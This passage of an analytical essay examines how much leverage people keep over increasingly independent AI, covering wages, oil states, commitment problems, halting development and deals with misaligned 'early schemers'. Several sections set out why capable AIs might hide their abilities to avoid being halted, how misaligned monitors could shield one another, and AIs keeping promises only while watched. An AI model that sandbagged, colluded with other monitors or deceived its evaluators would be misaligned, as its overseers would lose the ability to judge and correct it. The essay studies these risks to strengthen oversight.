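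Officials who approve grid connections have the most leverage before a data centre opens, because refusing a new connection harms the public fairly little, while cutting off a data centre that hospitals and banks already use would hurt many people besides its owner. But a refusal achieves little if the company can build its own power station or move to another country.

### What full automation would do to wages

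Labour is the input that most people supply. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which wages end up equal to the cost of the computing that replaces a worker. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, which need not.

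In the model, computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of workers would otherwise hold back growth. People alone may still do some supplementary work, but only where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Suppose replacing an hour of a person's work takes 10 units of computing, and each unit adds $2 to output. An employer will pay her up to $20 an hour, because hiring her frees computing that can add $20 to output elsewhere. The table shows what happens to 100 such workers as computing grows.

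| Units of computing | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 | 1% |

Wages never fall in this example, but a strike by all 100 workers would cut output by half at first and by only 1 per cent at the end. In a fully automated economy, labour's share of income is also the fraction of output that workers can withhold. According to Mohseni, AIs indifferent to people would give up at most that fraction in exchange for human work. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the automated economy "we would not be missed".

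Labour's share of income is a poor guide to workers' leverage today. It has been about 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, but if everybody stopped working, far more than 60 per cent of output would disappear, because machines can't yet run without people. AI could greatly reduce the output that would be lost if workers stopped, while their share of income barely changed.

The fall in labour's share could also take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If an AI needed as much computing as a brain to replace a worker, people would supply most of the economy's effective computing for years after AI could in principle do every job. But an AI may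 need far less computing than a brain, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

Restrepo also shows that, in the model, total wages stay at least as high as they were before AI. If they didn't, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the workers must compete with AIs for land or energy. The zone is their fallback if bargaining fails, and they have it only if they can keep the land. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

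Individual workers could still lose badly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, wages adjust gradually and people have time to move between tasks. If automation is instead waiting on technical discoveries, the wage for a skill drops suddenly once AI can do the last task that requires it.

An earlier model by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo, from 2018, suggests that workers might stay necessary. In it, machines take over old tasks while people move into new ones that machines can't yet do. Automation also makes labour cheaper, which gives firms a reason to invent more tasks for people. Mohseni accepts that AIs may continue to depend on people if new tasks keep appearing.

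The later model rules this out by assuming that AI can learn to do any kind of work. The main difference between the two models is therefore how quickly AI could learn a new task. If people learned a new job in a year and AI took ten years, workers could always withhold some labor that AI couldn't yet replace. If AI took a month, few people would train for the job, and employers would have little reason to teach them.

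### Why institutions have served people

Restrepo suggests taxing the income from computing to pay everyone, or treating computing as a public resource. Either would solve the problem of lost wages if governments were willing to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry that they might not be. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function.

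People influence these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because the institutions need them. Shops stock what people want because people earn wages to spend. States build schools because they need skilled workers, and some autocracies that did so, including South Korea and Taiwan, became democracies two generations later. An ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that spread it. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have by being needed may matter more than their deliberate influence, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

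A government's dependence on people is clearest in its security forces. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, especially if their relatives could be in it. An automated force would refuse only if somebody had designed it to.

People can lose their influence in this way without any AI seizing power. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human officers in charge may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while few similar requirements apply to AIs. Each decision to replace people with AIs can make sense to those who make it, even if they would all prefer that nobody did so.

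Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from an economy that no longer needed them would only move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on people's taxes, but people would depend on it for everything. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on influencing the state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

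People might live comfortably for a long time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In a worse case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

One objection to this argument is that societies already look after many people who will never work or fight for them, such as those with severe disabilities, so sympathy and law clearly have some effect. But these people have relatives and fellow citizens whose work the state still needs, and we have not yet seen how a state would behave if it needed nobody's work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios like this one also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while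 AIs still needed people for essential work, those people would keep some influence.

### The comparison with oil states

States that get most of their money from oil are the nearest thing to a test of how governments behave when they depend less on people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations invest in people for two reasons, which are that people bring in revenue and that they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A government funded by oil lacks the first reason. Drago and Laine expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies to behave similarly, and probably worse, because oil eventually runs out and people have to pump it, while AI would keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials as well.

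Oil states differ greatly in how their people fare, though. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had slightly over $8,000 in resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty.

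Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much the rulers feared revolt, since a credible threat of one can push an autocrat to build a welfare state. This suggests that people can keep some leverage after a government stops needing their taxes, as long as they can still threaten it. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones.

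Some who use the comparison overlook cases like Oman. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI use, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and Drago and Laine attribute its success to the strong democracy and honest civil service it had before finding oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove anything about institutions.

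That is a fair complaint about pairs of countries, and the statistical studies also disagree with one another. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But a country might depend on oil because bad government has ruined its other industries, so the dependence could be a result of bad government rather than its cause. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore looked at how each country changed over time, and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy. The 2011 version used data going back to 1800 and again found no evidence of a curse, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that the curse exists only in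 certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s. They note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic.

There is stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies, which is somewhat encouraging for people who live in a democracy now. However, even Norway's government needed its people for much more than revenue, because oil can't replace soldiers or judges as advanced AI might.

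The same commenter complains that Drago and Laine's scenario seems to assume that AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. If it kept improving, people would have to worry about the AIs as well as their own governments.

### Who holds the chokepoints

Oil makes a few people in Equatorial Guinea rich because they control it, and it does little for those who only live above it. Mohseni similarly proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal (its "disagreement payoff"), however badly the AI needs the input.

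In the earlier example of dividing 100, people got 25 with a deal and would have had 10 without one. Suppose those people were the only town that could supply the AI with power. Now suppose instead that three identical towns could each supply all the power the AI needs. If one asks for 25, another will offer to take 20, and a third 15. The bidding stops when the winner gets barely more than 10, and the AI keeps almost 90. The AI would still lose as much as before if it had no power at all, but it no longer needs any particular town to supply it.

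The towns could do better by forming a union. They would then gain 15 between them, as the single town did, and each would end up with 15 instead of 10. But a town that left the union and sold its power for 20 would gain another 5. The AI would also prefer this, because it would keep 80 instead of 75. So the union would last only if it could stop its members from leaving.

A chokepoint is an input that AIs need and can get from only one supplier or one united group. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, has long been the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A lorry driver's work may be just as essential to a data centre, but the company that needs it can choose from millions of drivers.

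Proposals to control AI through chips and data centres would give leverage to whoever exercises that control. In Mohseni's calculated example, a small elite that controls what the AI needs stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else starts to need a highly aligned AI much earlier. Until then, whether they do well depends on how the elite treats them.

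Averages can hide this. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and then one person in a hundred earns 60 times as much while the rest earn half as much. Average income rises by about 10 per cent, although 99 people in a hundred are much worse off.

Most people individually control no chokepoint. As customers they are even easier to replace than the towns, since losing one subscriber out of millions hardly affects a company. Legal authority is the best candidate for a chokepoint that ordinary people share. A company that wants to build a data centre in a particular country can't go to a second parliament for the licence, and in a democracy every voter has a small part in that decision. But countries that compete for data centres can undercut one another just as the towns did, so voters in a small country may have less leverage than their parliament's formal powers suggest.

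### Measuring what people could still withhold

A direct measure of leverage would show how much AIs' output falls when people withdraw. Most of the easier measures show something else.

One possible measure of how far AI research still depends on people is the share of it that AIs lead. Only developers have the records to measure this, and they have reasons to distort the figure, since a high one may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators. Even an accurate figure could mislead. Suppose AIs lead 90 of a company's 100 projects, but each of the 90 needs a person's help at some point to avoid failing. If the staff left, all 100 would fail. At another company, AIs lead only 30 of 100 projects but finish them without help, so those 30 would survive. The second company's AIs are more independent, though they lead fewer projects.

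How often people must intervene is therefore a better measure of AIs' dependence on people than how much of the work AIs lead. But this measure usually comes from developers too, and it shows only the leverage of the specialists who intervene, not that of other workers such as bus drivers.

Governments and outside economists can measure employment and wages. Falling employment in jobs that AI can do would be a useful warning, if researchers could separate it from the effects of a recession. But steady employment would not show that workers still had leverage, because in the economy Restrepo models, everyone can have a job and a decent wage even though a general strike would barely reduce output.

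Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A large rise in the share from AI companies would show that a government needed its citizens less for money, but not how it would treat them. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources and treat their citizens very differently.

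Kulveit and colleagues propose several further measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, how much AIs spend without supervision, and how hard laws have become for people to understand. These measures track influence more closely than wages do, though someone would have to decide whether a decision counts as an AI's when a manager approves whatever the AI recommends.

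Officials' power over data centres depends more on what happens to projects refused a grid connection than on how many are refused. Officials have real leverage if the refused projects are cancelled, but only a formal veto if most of them still open on time, with their own generators or in a neighbouring country.

Strikes, holidays and staff shortages offer a more direct test. Suppose a week-long strike cuts the output of an AI company's data centres by 40 per cent, and a similar strike two years later cuts it by 5 per cent. The strikers have lost most of their short-term leverage, even if their pay and numbers haven't changed. A week is too short to reveal dependence on spare parts or new chips, so someone would also have to estimate the loss over several years. A large loss protects workers only if the company can't avoid the next one by hiring replacements.

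## Whether people can secure lasting terms while they still have leverage

People still control nearly everything AIs run on, so they could try to trade some of that leverage now for terms that will outlast it. But an AI that expects to grow stronger can promise almost anything today and renegotiate later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have long studied it as a cause of war.

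### Why people can't rely on a growing power's promises

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that war destroys things. Two sides that agree on who would probably win can always find a division that both prefer to fighting, because peace leaves them more to share. They fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

Suppose people and an AI are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that value. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements about the odds are especially likely with AIs, because benchmark scores are little help in predicting how an AI would do in a war, and there are no past wars with AIs to learn from.

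Even if both sides know the odds, they may fight because the odds are changing. Suppose 100 is at stake in each of two years, and a war in the first year would settle both but destroy a fifth of the total, leaving 160. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next year. If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 160 = 128, and the AI can expect 32. Both would do better if people took 70 each year and the AI took 30, for totals of 140 and 60.

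But next year people could expect only 8 from a war, and an equal split of the surplus would leave them with 18. The AI would then have no reason to keep giving them 70. Even if it gave them all 100 in the first year, they would end up with 118, less than they could expect from attacking that year.

A state may attack a rival because it expects the rival to grow stronger, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. According to research that Goldstein cites, rational parties can often negotiate through a gradual shift in power, but a sudden one is more dangerous. He therefore proposes limiting how fast AIs improve. He also warns that some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, so humans and AIs may find it unusually hard to compromise on one.

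A war between people and AIs might be hard to contain. Human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, so people would have nothing similar to spare. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. That might limit a war, but AIs with their own land and power stations would also need people less.

### Halting when both sides could gain

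People could halt AI development instead of attacking. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first period, people can either halt development and keep the terms they have, or let it continue and bargain again with a more capable AI.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI with an alignment of 0.8 leaves people all the resources in the first period, which gives them a payoff of 0.95. In the second period, resources are more than three times as productive, so people need only 30 per cent of them to get the same payoff. The AI's capability has risen from 2 to 100, so it could use the other 70 per cent to produce 70 units towards its own goal, compared with none before. Both sides could therefore gain from continuing. But Mohseni finds that people would halt in 86 per cent of the combinations of independence and bargaining weight tried for the second period, because the new bargain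 would leave them worse off than halting.

With an AI that doesn't care about people at all, they would halt wastefully in only 65 per cent of the combinations. The more caring AI gives them a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. In this example, the problem disappears only when alignment is above about 0.995.

A binding promise would also solve the problem. If the AI could commit itself in the first period to leaving people 30 per cent in the second, they could safely let it continue. However, the enforcement mechanism would have to work against an AI that might by then be able to get around it. Mohseni recommends setting up such mechanisms early, because the terms of the promise must also be negotiated, and people will get better terms while they can still halt development.

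### Why capable AIs might hide what they can do

People also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, because too many such AIs are misaligned. In this example, a capable AI gets a payoff of 10 if it continues and 0 if it is halted, and hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 1. If evaluators catch 60 per cent of the AIs that hide, the average payoff from hiding is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. The AI does better by hiding as long as evaluators catch fewer than 90 per cent.

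An aligned AI has the same incentive to hide its capabilities as a misaligned one, and its incentive may be stronger if it expects to do people a lot of good. In Mohseni's model, aligned and misaligned AIs therefore hide equally often, so people who catch an AI hiding learn nothing about its alignment. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would not trust a low score. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on tests.

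The result also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that cared only about people's welfare might deceive them for their own good, but one that also valued honesty, or respected their right to stop it, would reveal what it could do. If developers could reliably build AIs like that, concealment would be evidence of misalignment.

Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide. People could also reward AIs for honesty. In the example, an AI would do better to come forward if the reward were worth more than 3.

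### Making deals with AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how such payments might work. A schemer is a misaligned AI that behaves well when it has to, while looking for ways to advance its own goals. An early schemer is too weak to have much chance of taking over and can expect a more capable AI to replace it soon. That successor may well have different goals, so the early schemer has its own reasons to help people prevent a later takeover.

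The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, and report security holes or the signals that AIs use to collude. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless.

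Suppose an early AI has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future and a later one has a 50 per cent chance, which leaves people with 49 per cent. With the early AI's help, people could cut the later AI's chance to 30 per cent and raise their own to 70 per cent. If they promised the early AI 2 per cent of whatever they kept, it would expect 1.4 per cent of the future and people would expect 68.6 per cent, so both would gain. If the AI thought people had only a 50 per cent chance of honouring the promise, its expected share would fall to 0.7 per cent, and it would refuse unless they offered about 3 per cent.

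An AI has good reasons to doubt people's promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs in tests, and that developers largely control what AIs see and believe. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies announce a special phrase and use it only when they are telling an AI the truth. Companies would block the phrase from ordinary users' messages so that nobody else could fake it, and would also try to compensate AIs that suffered for helping them.

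*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* raises other difficulties. A company has no authority to promise an AI part of humanity's future. If progress is fast, AIs may quickly go from being controllable without a deal to being too powerful to buy off. People also can't immediately check some of what they'd pay for, such as a promise not to attempt a takeover. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon. For instance, a retired AI could point out when its copies had sabotaged research, and people could check the evidence before paying.

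Such deals could give people valuable evidence and more time, but they wouldn't bind later AIs. At best, they would make those AIs more likely to believe people's promises, which isn't enough if the AIs don't need anything people can offer.

### Choice as a sanction

People might get lasting protection without any promises if AIs that served them well kept displacing those that didn't. Mohseni defines a sanction as any loss imposed on a misaligned AI, whether customers leave it, monitors penalise it or its developer retires it.

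Suppose each aligned AI leaves 10 per cent of its resources to people, while each misaligned AI leaves them nothing. If AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, misaligned ones will spread faster unless sanctions take more than 10 per cent of their resources on average. For example, if a misaligned AI had a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose all its business, its expected loss would be only 5 per cent. Misaligned AIs would gradually replace aligned ones, even though people were free to switch between them.

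Suppose monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs and take half of what each caught AI has. A misaligned AI's expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of what it has, so misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, misaligned monitors may not report the others, and detection falls as misalignment spreads.

| Share of AIs that are misaligned | Expected loss if full detection is 0.8 | Expected loss if full detection is 0.3 |
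|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 33% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Misaligned AIs gain ground once their expected loss from being caught falls below 0.1. The tipping point comes when 75 per cent of AIs are misaligned if honest monitors would catch 80 per cent of cases, but at only 33 per cent if they would catch 30 per cent. If they would catch fewer than 20 per cent, even a single misaligned AI can start a takeover. Detection could fall that low if AIs learn to hide their abilities.

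Monitors from outside the population can work better in the long run even if they are worse at detecting misalignment. In the example, human inspectors who caught only 25 per cent of misaligned AIs would impose an expected loss of 0.125 however far misalignment had spread, so the misaligned share of the population would always shrink. If the penalty were harsher, so that a misaligned AI lost everything when caught, inspectors would have to catch only one in ten.

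Mohseni also simulated selection during an imagined transition to independent AI, with four fifths of the AIs starting at an alignment of 0.99 or more. People's average payoff fell below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way through the transition if the mix of AIs stayed fixed, but less than a third of the way through if selection was fast.

These results assume that AIs spread according to the resources they keep. Today, developers decide which models to copy, which is more like breeding than natural selection, and they could breed for loyalty. The results also assume that misaligned monitors protect one another, but a misaligned AI might turn the others in if people rewarded it enough.

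### Why one kind AI may not be enough

Earlier arguments relied partly on the chance that at least one of many AIs would be aligned. Mohseni points out that caring for people is a public good, which makes such an AI harder to rely on. If several AIs want people to do well, each benefits when another gives resources to help them, so each would rather leave the giving to the others.

An AI that pays people anyway will fall behind. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, which grow by 10 per cent a year. The first reinvests all its income. The second gives people an amount equal to a tenth of the two AIs' combined income and reinvests what it has left. This takes a fifth of the second AI's income at first, and a larger share as the first AI gets richer. After about 65 years, the second AI's entire income is less than a tenth of the combined total, so it can no longer support people at the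 same level, even though it cares about them as much as before.

The kind AI in this example can only give away its own resources. If it could tax the other AI, or persuade people and other AIs to penalise that AI, it would no longer have to support people alone. A single aligned AI with the power to enforce rules might therefore be enough, but people would then depend on its goals staying aligned.

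### Keeping the means to impose costs

In Mohseni's model, once AIs need nothing from people, the only leverage people have left is the ability to harm AIs, so the paper recommends preserving that ability. For example, people could keep a way to cut power to data centres without any AI's cooperation.

A threat to shut down every AI will deter an AI only if it expects people to carry it out. Suppose the shutdown would do people 50 units of harm, because hospitals, banks and food deliveries all rely on AIs. If an AI breaks a promise and does people 20 units of harm, it can expect them to put up with it, because the shutdown would hurt them more. They would be more likely to shut down a single data centre if that did them only 5 units of harm, so several small penalties may deter an AI better than one large one.

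Laws could outlast people's leverage, but Mohseni argues that people would then rely on the alignment of whichever AI enforced those laws, or on a constraint built into the AI, which is also a form of alignment.

### The power to halt in 2026

All these plans depend on people being able to halt or punish AIs when they need to. In 2026, developers showed that they can at least stop parts of their own work. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

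The companies probably gave something up by making these pauses, so the pauses are more than talk. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it could start again. The pauses don't show that anyone else could make a company stop, or that a company would stop for years.

A company can also change its promises. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy makes commercial sense, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But under this policy, close competition, which is good for customers, can release the company from its commitment to pause.

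In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. Unlike coordinating the industry's pace, this step doesn't require other companies to take part.

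The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. It asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, and use an independent outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a fourth layer, an independent board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. These layers could help companies find problems, but none sets a point at which a company must stop.

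The signatories have since promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord allows for the measures to become law later. Until then, a company that hires and pays its own auditor can presumably choose a lenient one.

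### Whether competition makes a joint halt harder

Customers who are free to leave a developer that treats them badly can also leave one that pauses to make its AI safer. If a developer lost 2 per cent of its remaining customers for every week it paused while its rivals continued, it would lose about 4 per cent of its customers in a two-week pause and about 41 per cent in a six-month pause.

If all developers halted together, none would lose customers to the others, but each would be tempted to cheat. If there were two equal companies, one that secretly carried on could at most double its business. If there were ten, it could grow tenfold, and each company would have nine others to watch instead of one. A voluntary halt is therefore harder to keep when customers have more companies to choose from.

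Competition also has some advantages. Rivals have a strong motive to expose a company that breaks an agreement, as long as they aren't breaking it themselves. A single dominant developer could halt development without asking anyone, but if it refused, its customers couldn't switch to another developer.

A government could avoid much of this conflict by applying the same limits to every developer. The woman choosing a manager for her savings would still have five to choose from, and none would lose her business by obeying a halt. But a government can do this only within its own jurisdiction, so a halt that covered both American and Chinese developers would require their governments to agree. Those governments would face a commitment problem of their own if each feared the other would secretly pull ahead.

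### What would show that a commitment holds

We learn little when a company keeps a promise that is easy to keep. Under the accord, we would learn much more if an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a profitable release until it had fixed the fault, even though a rival was about to overtake it. It would be better still if the auditor could publish its findings without the company's permission.

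Governments could test a joint halt with drills. Inspectors would ask all the companies, without warning, to suspend their largest training runs for 48 hours, and would check the data centres' power use and computing records. If one company kept going, the others would learn how quickly inspectors could detect cheating and whether anyone would punish it. A successful drill would show only that people could stop the companies for two days, so governments would also have to test longer halts, which are more expensive.

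Developers could test whether AIs keep their promises in a similar way. They could make a deal with an AI when it had little to gain by breaking the deal, then gradually make breaking it more profitable and apparently harder to detect. They would repeat the test with more capable versions, including versions that inherited a deal from an earlier model. If the AIs kept their promises only while they thought someone was watching, people would know not to rely on those promises after losing their leverage. If the AIs kept their promises throughout, that would be encouraging, though a capable AI might recognise the test and behave well until the stakes were real.

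People's promises need testing too. A developer could start paying AIs for small, checkable services now and publish every deal, including any it broke. Later AIs could learn from that record whether earlier ones had benefited from coming forward.
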